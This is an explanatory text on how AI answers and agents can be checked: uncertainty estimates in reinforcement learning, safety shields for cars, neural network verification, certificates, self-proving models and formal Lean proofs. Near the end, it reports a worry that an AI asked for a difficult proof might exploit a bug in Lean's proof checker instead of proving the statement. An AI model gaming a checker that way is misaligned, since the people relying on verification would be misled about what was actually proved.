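Suppose the tester measures the distance every 0.1 seconds and knows that it can't change faster than 20 metres per second. No moment is more than 0.05 seconds from a measurement, so the distance is always within one metre of the nearest measurement. If the smallest measurement is three metres, the car never comes closer than two metres. The tester has to get the limit of 20 metres per second from knowledge of the car, since the measurements alone can't establish it.

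Without such knowledge, a tester can still make the chance of a wrong verdict as small as desired, under fairly mild assumptions, but this can take many tests. If 3,000 simulated drives produce no crash, the rule for clean tests gives 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about 0.1% per drive. That bound applies only to drives like the simulated ones. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, consider it intractable to make modern self-driving cars and drones safe through testing alone.

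If there are finitely many states and actions, there can be guarantees about what an agent will learn given unlimited experience. Platzer adds the condition that the agent's initial policy must not rule out any action, because otherwise the agent might never try the only good one.

### Estimating how uncertain a value is

Developers can train several value networks and measure how much they disagree, as with an ensemble of classifiers. If five networks put the value of accelerating at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the average is 12 and the variance, which is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, is 2. Even if all five networks agreed on the average total reward, the actual total would still vary by chance, for example because of the wind.

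Clements and colleagues estimate both kinds of uncertainty with two networks. Each predicts the whole range of possible total rewards as a list of quantiles, such as a low, a middling and a high result. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two networks' predictions of quantile $i$, the estimates are

$$\text{epistemic} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}\bigl[(a_i - b_i)^2\bigr], \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \text{cov}(a_i, b_i)$$

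Suppose one network predicts quantiles of 2, 6 and 10, and the other predicts 4, 8 and 12. They differ by 2 everywhere, so the epistemic variance is half the squared difference, or 2. The covariance between their predictions, which estimates the aleatoric part, is about 10.7, so most of the uncertainty comes from chance. The spread of a single network's quantiles would be a biased estimate of the aleatoric part, because errors in the quantiles also affect their spread.

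An agent can be uncertain about the values of its actions and still be confident about which action is better. Suppose it estimates the value of accelerating at 12 and of coasting at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference of 2 has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and accelerating is better with a probability of 92%. But if both actions lead onto the same unfamiliar bridge, the two estimates may be wrong by similar amounts, and the agent could be almost certain which action is better.

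### Passing uncertainty back from later states

An agent may know exactly what reward it will get for its next step and still be unsure of the step's value, because it has rarely visited the states that follow. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, showed how to carry this uncertainty back to the present. Their equation has the same form as the ordinary Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its average reward $\mu$ plus the average value of what comes next:

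$$Q(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \sum_j w_j Q_j$$

Here $Q_j$ is the value of one possible next state and action, and $w_j$ is its probability under the agent's policy. In the simplest case, the agent knows these probabilities but is unsure of the average rewards. If it never returns to a state within one episode, and its errors about different rewards are independent, the variance of $Q$ is the sum of two variances:

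$$\text{Var}\,Q = \text{Var}\,\mu + \text{Var}\Bigl(\sum_j w_j Q_j\Bigr) \leq \text{Var}\,\mu + \sum_j w_j\,\text{Var}\,Q_j$$

The inequality holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Turning it into an equation gives a quantity $u$ that is never smaller than the true variance:

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_j w_j u_j$$

In this simple case, the local uncertainty $\nu$ is the variance of the average reward. If the transition probabilities are also uncertain, $\nu$ has a second term for that uncertainty, and the $w_j$ are calculated from the expected probabilities. To compute $u$, a program sets it to zero after the last step and works backwards.

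Suppose a route has ten steps, and the average reward of each has a variance of 0.1. The equation gives the route a variance of 1, and so a standard deviation of 1. Many earlier methods added up standard deviations instead, which gives 10 × 0.316, or about 3.2. This makes the route look about three times as uncertain as a single step with a variance of 1, although the two are equally uncertain. An agent using such a method would have to try the long route ten times as often to bring its estimated uncertainty down to the same level.

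The uncertainty Bellman equation can also overstate uncertainty. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state whose value the agent knows and to one whose value has a variance of 16. The action's value is the average of the two, so its variance is 0.25 × 16 = 4, but the equation gives 0.5 × 16 = 8. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) derives a version that gives the exact variance by letting the local term be negative. Here that term would be −4, reducing the 8 to 4. In a small example from the paper, the true variance was 15.7 and an earlier upper bound gave 21.3.

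These two studies used uncertainty mainly for exploration, which means choosing actions during training to learn more. O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced a standard agent's random exploration with a preference for uncertain actions, and its performance improved on 51 of 57 Atari games. Clements and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty to explore and aleatoric uncertainty to avoid risk, and their agent fell off the cliff less often than the agents they compared it with. Faster learning suggests that the estimates contain useful information, but it doesn't show that a user could rely on them to identify wrong actions.

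### Do agents recognise unfamiliar states?

In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent's uncertainty rises in states unlike those it trained on. They took a deep Q-network, a common agent that estimates Q-values with a neural network, and added four methods for estimating uncertainty in classifiers and similar networks. The methods were Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble, an evidential network and deep kernel learning, which compares a state's features with learned reference points and gives a higher uncertainty as the similarity falls.

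The agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a two-part robot arm, and land a spacecraft in simulation. Charpentier and colleagues then replaced the agents' observations with random noise and measured how well epistemic uncertainty separated ten episodes of noise from ten normal ones. They did this for 20 saved versions of each agent from each of five training runs. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network had very high AUROC values. Dropout and ensembles did poorly, even with 80 dropout samples or 80 networks. On the pole task, ensembles of 10 networks did about as well as ensembles of 80.

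Under some technical conditions, the two better methods provably become highly uncertain for extreme inputs, whereas an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes more confident. The evidential network was the only one whose epistemic uncertainty fell during training, as it should when an agent gains experience. Shen and colleagues later found evidential estimates that hardly changed as training sets grew, so this result may not hold for other designs.

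Pure noise is an easy test because it looks nothing like a real state. A video of the spacecraft shows a more realistic case, in which the agent's observations contain errors. With moderate errors, the evidential agent avoided crashing but became more uncertain as it moved away from the landing zone. With errors four times as large, its uncertainty rose sharply as it approached the ground, and then it crashed. A single video can't show how often such a rise in uncertainty would come before a failure.

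Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, used harder tests. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a popular training method in which one network chooses actions and another estimates the value of each state. They changed gravity, friction or body dimensions for simulated robots, and showed game-playing agents later levels that those agents had never reached. Besides dropout and ensembles, they tried Masksembles, which uses a few fixed, overlapping parts of one network as the members of an ensemble. These are AUROC values for five of the eight tasks, where the first three scores measure disagreement about the value of a state:

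| Score | Ant robot | Swimmer robot | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Highest action probability | not applicable | not applicable | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The ensemble's score of 0.17 on the ant task means it was usually more certain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. Its members also walked badly, earning a reward of 989 compared with 5,190 for an ordinary agent. This may be because PPO requires each network to learn from its own recent behaviour, and the members shared their data. Masksembles earned 4,885 on the same task, but on Space Invaders it scored about a third less than the ordinary agent. Developers may therefore have to accept a worse agent to get a better warning signal.

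The last row shows that the action probabilities, which resemble a classifier's softmax values, were useless for this purpose. Bykovets and colleagues explain that a low probability may only mean several actions are equally good. For example, an agent driving a car that can pass an obstacle on either side might give each side a probability of 50%, even though both choices are right.

Uncertainty can also be high when the action isn't wrong. The ant's value uncertainty was high whenever it lost contact with the ground, including at the start of each episode, when it drops from the air. Its choice of action makes little difference while it is falling.

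In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) also compare uncertainty with actual errors in value. They describe existing estimates of value uncertainty as brittle. Their method adds fixed random functions to the value estimate and trains a network to cancel them in the states the agent visits. If a random function equals 3 in a visited state, the network learns to output −3 there. In a state far from any visited one, the network has not learned what to cancel, so some of the random function usually remains. The size of this remainder indicates how unfamiliar the state is.

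With ordinary training, the random functions mixed with the reward and made the value estimates unstable. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore trained the part that learns from rewards separately from the parts that track uncertainty. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole, the uncertainty estimates then detected rarely visited states better and correlated more strongly with the error in the estimated value. Most of their other experiments are about exploration.

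None of these three studies measured how well uncertainty separates right actions from wrong ones. An agent may choose the right action despite a large error in its value estimate, if its estimates for the other actions are off by a similar amount. It may also choose a wrong action in a familiar state.

### Overriding unsafe actions

For some machines, it is possible to check an action without estimating the agent's uncertainty at all. In shielding, a program compares each action the agent proposes with a rule that people have proved safe, and overrides the action if it breaks the rule. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, do this in three steps:

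1. People describe the machine's physics and the permitted actions in a mathematical model. They then prove, with a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, that no sequence of permitted actions leads to an accident.
2. A method called ModelPlex turns the model into two formulas that a program can check while the machine is running. The controller monitor checks whether a proposed action is permitted, and the model monitor checks whether the machine's last movement agreed with the model.
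3. As long as the movements agree with the model, the agent can choose only permitted actions.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on a safety model for self-driving cars, describes ModelPlex as a way to finish a proof while the car is driving. The study explains that the program inserts measured values into a formula that people derived beforehand, so each check is only arithmetic.

An example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. A car with speed $v$ and braking rate $b$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2b$, which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. After every decision, the car must still have enough room to stop.

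If the car accelerates at rate $A$ for a time $T$, it covers $vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2$ and reaches a speed of $v + AT$. It may therefore accelerate only if the distance ahead is at least

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} = 2.01 + \frac{20.2^2}{10} \approx 42.8 \text{ metres}$$

Coasting for 0.1 seconds uses up 2 metres and leaves the speed unchanged, so the car needs 42 metres ahead to coast. It has to brake if it has between 40 and 42 metres. Braking never breaks the rule, because the distance the car covers while braking equals the reduction in its stopping distance. So if the car has room to stop at one decision, it has a permitted action that leaves room to stop at the next, and so on for any number of decisions. The argument covers every choice the agent could make, even if its network is untrained.

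### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the obstacle stays still, that the measurements are correct, and that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s². If a wet road reduced this to 4 m/s², the car would need 53 metres of clear road ahead to accelerate safely. The shield would still allow it to accelerate with 43 metres ahead, and the car would then hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s even if it braked as hard as it could.

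*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that renaming a file that describes a bouncing ball to "car" and proving it safe does not make any actual car safer.

The model monitor can detect some of these problems. On the wet road, the car would lose 0.4 m/s in its first 0.1 seconds of braking instead of 0.5, which contradicts the model, but by then it might be too late to stop. Fulton and Platzer's guarantee holds only while the model monitor finds no violation. After a violation, their agent may try any action. In early experiments, rewarding the agent for returning to states that the model describes reduced the number of unsafe states.

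According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the central result about ModelPlex is that the system is safe whenever ModelPlex's formula is true for the current measurements and choices. The system may still be safe when the formula is false, because some monitors are stricter than necessary and raise false alarms.

Developers can allow for errors by assuming the worst case. If the distance sensor may read up to half a metre too high, the shield should require a reading of 43.3 metres. If the brakes may slow the car by only 4 m/s², it should require 53 metres, although the car will then drive more cautiously on dry roads too. If a neural network estimates the distance from a camera image, developers may not know how large its error can be, and the proof then depends on an error limit that is hard to verify.

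### Safe actions and good ones

A safety proof doesn't identify the best action. With 100 metres ahead, the car in the example may accelerate, coast or brake, and all three are safe. Staying parked is also safe, but the car would never reach its destination. Fulton and Platzer therefore use reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions. In preliminary experiments with a simple model of adaptive cruise control, their agent found safe policies faster than it did without the restrictions.

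The shield can also affect what the agent learns. Platzer describes a car that learns to accelerate at full speed all the time because its safety system will always brake before a collision. The car would never hit anything, but its passengers would probably think it drives badly.

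## What can be proved about an answer instead of estimated?

The car's braking rule is safe whatever the agent chooses, so nobody has to estimate how often the agent chooses badly. Similar proofs are sometimes possible for answers. One kind shows that a network's output meets a specification, a precise statement of what counts as correct or safe, for every input in some region. Another shows that a particular answer is right, whatever system produced it.

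### Every point in a square

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, explain how to prove something about a network with an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, four hidden units and two output scores:

$$z_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

$$z_3 = \max(0,\, z_1 + 3z_2), \qquad z_4 = \max(0,\, -z_1 + 2z_2)$$

$$y_1 = z_3, \qquad y_2 = -2z_3 - z_4$$

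The specification is that $y_1 \geq y_2$ whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1. These inputs fill a square with infinitely many points, so no number of tests can cover them all. But we can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers:

1. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2. Replacing negative values with zero puts $z_1$ and $z_2$ between 0 and 2.
2. So $z_1 + 3z_2$ lies between 0 and 8, and $z_3$ does too. The sum $-z_1 + 2z_2$ lies between −2 and 4, which puts $z_4$ between 0 and 4.
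3. The first output equals $z_3$, so it is at least 0. The second is minus two numbers that are never negative, so it is at most 0.

Therefore $y_1 \geq 0 \geq y_2$ at every point of the square. The calculation treats the weights as plain numbers, so it works even though nobody can say what any individual weight means.

The proof covers the specification exactly as written. Both scores are zero in a quarter of the square, where $x_1 \leq -|x_2|$, so a specification that the first score is strictly higher would have been false.

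### Tighter bounds and exact solvers

Plain ranges can be too loose to prove a claim that is true. Suppose we want to show that $y_1$ never exceeds 6.5. Its highest value in the square is 6, at the corner where $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, but the ranges only show that it is at most 8. They allow $z_1$ and $z_2$ to equal 2 at the same time, although each reaches 2 at a different corner. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer.

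Bound propagation reduces them by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If the number $h$ coming into a unit lies between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$, two straight lines enclose the unit's output:

$$\alpha h \;\leq\; \max(0, h) \;\leq\; \frac{u\,(h - l)}{u - l}$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. For $z_1$ and $z_2$, the upper line is $h/2 + 1$, which gives

$$z_1 + 3z_2 \;\leq\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + 3\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 4 \;\leq\; 7$$

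This is better than 8 but still above 6.5. Computer scientists call such a method sound but incomplete, because it never confirms a false specification but may fail to confirm a true one.

Cutting the region into pieces, a strategy called branch and bound, gives tighter bounds. In the half of the square where $x_2$ is positive, plain ranges show that $y_1$ is at most 5. In the other half the bound is 7, but cutting that half again at $x_2 = -0.5$ lowers it to 6.5 in one piece and 5.5 in the other. Three pieces are therefore enough for the proof.

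Each hidden unit either passes on its incoming number or outputs zero, and exact solvers split the problem into cases by fixing which of the two each unit does. Within each case, the whole network is linear and easy to solve. In the example, the number coming into $z_3$ is never negative, so only three units are left to fix and there are at most eight cases. To prove the original specification, Kwiatkowska and Zhang give a solver the network's equations and ask for an input with $y_1 < y_2$. The solver finds that none exists. If one did, the solver would return it as a counterexample.

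With 1,000 undecided units there are $2^{1000}$ cases, a number with 302 digits. Solvers skip most of them in practice, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

When a tool cannot prove the specification for the whole region, it may still prove it for part of the region. In the small network, one approximate method proved $y_1 \geq y_2$ for 94.3% of the square after a single refinement. But this percentage measures area, and the inputs that occur in use could be concentrated in the other 5.7%.

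### The 2026 competition

Every year, researchers compare their verification tools on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round, which had 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 tasks. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, came first. Researchers at Stony Brook University created the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. A deliberately minimal program that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting came ninth.

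The networks are small by current standards. Those for avoiding aircraft collisions have five inputs and about 13,000 weights, and the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million weights. Platzer gives a trillion for the largest language models of 2024, about 7,000 times as many.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually don't know the correct verdict in advance. If the tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. They have no similarly quick way to check a report that the specification holds, so nobody would notice if every tool wrongly reported that it did.

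Some entries also give weaker results than a proof. SobolBox, for instance, samples inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs. It can report that a specification holds, and its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound.

Rounding is another problem, because many tools reason about exact numbers while a computer running the network rounds at every step. Near the limit of a specification, the two can lead to different verdicts, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold for the network as it actually runs. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues gave full points for counterexamples that missed an output condition by no more than 0.0001, but didn't use them to mark other tools' answers as wrong.

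### Stable but wrong

For image classifiers, a common specification is that small changes to an image don't change the answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a network $f$ as robust at an input $x$ with correct label $y$ if

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x$$

One network classifies a dashboard photo of a red traffic light as green after a single pixel changes. For a photo of a "keep right" sign, a search method proved that no change smaller than 1.463 alters the answer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.463 is enough to change any two of them completely, but not three. The smallest change the method found that alters the answer was about 3, which left open whether any change between 1.463 and 3 could do so.

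The definition includes the correct label, which someone with a new photo doesn't know. Without it, a tool can prove only that the network gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood. A network that outputs "raining" for every image passes this test at any distance. The classifier that learned darkness instead of rain might also pass with a wrong answer on a photo of a dry night, because the photo is still dark after small changes to its pixels.

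A proof that small changes to a photo can't change the network's answer is more useful when someone has already checked that answer. If the network is right about whether a test photo shows rain, and such small changes can't affect whether it does, then the network is right about every photo the proof covers. But new photos are almost never that close to a test photo. Even two shots of the same street taken a few seconds apart differ slightly in a great many pixels.

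Distance is harder to define for text. One approach treats two texts as close if they differ by only a few substituted words. Kwiatkowska and Zhang cite a study in which models trained to withstand such substitutions still failed when the grammar or meaning of a sentence changed. They suggest that a better specification for language would deal with phenomena such as negation and sarcasm.

A specification can concern correctness more directly if the inputs have a known meaning. For example, if a network controls a car's brakes and its inputs are the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, the specification might require the car to brake whenever the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. A tool can try to prove this for all speeds and distances at once. Shields for reinforcement learning agents instead check a similar rule at each decision.

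### Checking an answer without examining the network

A proof about one answer can leave the network out altogether. In 1977, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices. Suppose a program reports that $AB = C$, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying them again in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds's method instead picks a list $r$ of 1,000 random zeros and ones, and tests whether

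$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes about three million multiplications. If $C$ is correct, the two sides are always equal. If any of its million entries is wrong, the two sides differ with probability at least one half. After 20 rounds with fresh random lists, the chance of missing the error is below one in a million.

This probability comes from the checker's random choices, so unlike an error rate measured on test questions, it applies to every wrong matrix, including one that somebody designed to look right.

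In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea into a general theory of program checking. Certifying algorithms take a related approach. They return a certificate with each answer, which is extra information that lets a simple checker confirm the answer.

Suppose a program has to decide whether dinner guests can sit at two tables without any rivals sharing a table. If it answers yes, the certificate is a seating plan. If it answers no, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests, each a rival of the next, such as Ann, Ben and Cem, who are all rivals. Two of those three would have to share a table. The host can check either certificate without knowing how the program works, even if the program is a neural network.

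### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues train networks to supply such proofs. Their self-proving model first gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$, then tries to prove to a verifier $V$ that the answer is right. The verifier is a fairly simple, human-written program that may send the model several rounds of queries before it accepts or rejects.

The verifier has to meet two conditions. Completeness means that a suitable prover $P^*$ can always get the correct answer $F^*(x)$ accepted:

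$$\Pr\left[\,\langle V, P^*\rangle(x, F^*(x)) \text{ accepts}\,\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every } x$$

Soundness means that no prover $P$, however powerful, can get a wrong answer accepted with a probability above some small $s$:

$$\Pr\left[\,\langle V, P\rangle(x, y) \text{ accepts}\,\right] \leq s \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } y \neq F^*(x)$$

Bob's grader approved 20% of wrong answers, but that figure was a measured average. Here, people prove the limit $s$ by analysing the verifier, and it holds for every question.

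The model has to meet a third condition, verifiability. A model $P_\theta$ is $\beta$-self-proving if

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim P_\theta(x)}\left[\,\langle V, P_\theta\rangle(x, y) \text{ accepts}\,\right] \geq \beta$$

Like accuracy, this is an average over questions, but Bob can see whether the verifier accepted the answer to his own question.

Amit and colleagues point out that, in theory, suitable verifiers exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. However, the prover may also need that much time.

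### The greatest common divisor of 252 and 105

For their experiments, Amit and colleagues chose a much easier task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 105 the answer is 21. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers, here −2 and 5, and the verifier checks that

$$252 \cdot (-2) + 105 \cdot 5 = -504 + 525 = 21$$

and that 21 divides both 252 and 105, which it does, 12 times and 5 times.

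These checks prove that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105. Any number that divides both also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 21. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 21, and 21 is itself a common divisor.

Suppose a model answers 7 instead. This passes the second check, because 7 divides both numbers. But for any whole numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$252a + 105b = 21\,(12a + 5b)$$

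is a multiple of 21, so it can't equal 7. The wrong answer has no certificate, and no amount of persuasion from the model can change that. An answer that is too large fails the other check. For 42 there is a suitable pair, −4 and 10, but 42 doesn't divide 105. In this proof system, $s$ is zero.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

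| Training | Correct answers | Proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers with certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Certificates with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the third row, the model wrote its own certificates and learned from those that the verifier accepted. This method didn't require any correct certificates to copy, but the run took more than a month. In the last row, the training examples also included steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor. Each training run of this type took about 75 minutes.

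Although the model with no proved answers had the most correct ones, a user may prefer the model in the last row. Of its 1,000 answers, 960 come with a proof and are certainly right. Of the other 40, about 26 are right and 14 wrong, so a missing proof is a strong warning. In the second row, about 385 of the 397 unproved answers are right, so a missing proof is a much weaker warning.

A neural network isn't necessary for this task, because Euclid's algorithm solves it perfectly and can also produce the certificate. But the experiment shows that a network can learn to prove most of its answers. A practical limit is that each task required its own model.

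Amit and colleagues note that reinforcement learning of this kind has since become widespread in training large language models, where developers reward answers that a program can verify. This training may improve the models' answers, but it doesn't give a user any proof unless the user also receives something to check.

### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics has the most general system of certificates. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People usually write these proofs in a special programming language, such as Lean, and a computer checks them.

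Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. AI made the process much faster in 2026, when Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. The communities had checked four things:

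1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own machines.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the full proof.

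According to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one of the independent checkers took about 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because someone can "prove" any statement in Lean by adding it as a new axiom.

None of these checks depended on how reliable the AI is. The mathematicians would have been just as certain if the model had failed a thousand times before producing this proof. They also didn't have to understand the proof, and the communities said they looked forward to work that explains its new ideas.

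### Programs that can't crash

The same approach works for software. Developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project.

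The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program turned each existing fuzzing test into a formal specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the tested code crash. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so fuzzing can try only a negligible share of them. A typical proof had about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

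Trying to prove the code correct also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, let some inputs write past the end of a block of memory. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

Most of these proofs don't show that the libraries work correctly. A program that reads a file and returns the wrong contents without crashing would satisfy the specification. For the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the format.

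### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement expresses what somebody wanted to know.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for $n \geq 3$. The Lean statement also covers zero, because Lean's natural numbers include it, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

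Trying to prove the statement would expose that mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. If someone typed "$n < 0$" instead of "$n \geq 3$", the statement would be trivially true, since no natural number is below zero, and a one-line proof would pass every check.

For Fermat's theorem, a mathematician who knows Lean can spot such errors in seconds. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. According to Xena, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that aren't yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which AI wrote. Xena says its writer had not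 met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and it considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that they are right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, but formal proofs are supposed to replace this kind of indirect evidence.

There is little data on how often formal statements differ from what people meant. Xena looked at a collection of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

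The 13% shows that a reader can't rely on the mere presence of checked code. It doesn't measure how often a translation that attempts the main theorem gets it wrong. These 38 cases aren't failed translations, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. Leaving out formal proofs has risks too. Three papers in the collection, none with Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error.

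The same problem arises with software. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, argue that choosing the right specification and assumptions has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They also warn that a proof may be about a model of a program rather than the program itself. If an AI rewrites a program in Lean and proves that the new version has no bugs, the original may still have one. Anthropic's proofs avoid much of this risk because they are about the compiled code, though they still rely on a description of how the chip carries out each instruction.

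### Can the checker be wrong?

Soundness is a property of the checker's design, and the program that implements it may contain bugs. In Lean, a small component called the kernel has to approve every proof. A serious bug in the kernel could let someone prove a contradiction such as $0 = 1$, from which any statement could then be proved.

For years, such bugs were very rare. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became good at finding them that year, and that several turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being told to.

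One defence against a faulty checker is to use several, because programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share the same fault. Lean's developers encourage people to write new checkers, and there are now 36.

Breitner's solution was a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it and another verified checker for the Riemann hypothesis. According to their statement, the formal proofs show that neither program can accept a false proof if set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Someone could still doubt set theory in principle, but that doubt would extend to nearly all of mathematics, not just this answer.

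### Questions without a specification

All of these proofs need a formal statement of what a correct answer is. Such statements exist in mathematics and for some questions about software, but not for whether a scan shows cancer. Doctors can settle that question with a biopsy, but no formula links the pixels of the scan to the result. A specification could instead require the answer to agree with another network's, but proving that would only show that the answer is as reliable as the other network's.

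A prediction such as a 60% risk of cancer is even harder to prove, because it depends on how often similar patients have the disease. Developers can prove that the arithmetic behind the 60% is correct, but they have to learn that frequency by observing patients.

Partial specifications are often possible, however. For a system that recommends a drug dose, developers could specify the maximum permitted dose and prove that no combination of weight, age and kidney function leads to a higher one. The proof wouldn't show whether 40 or 60 milligrams would be better for a particular patient, because that depends on how her body responds, which the specification doesn't cover.
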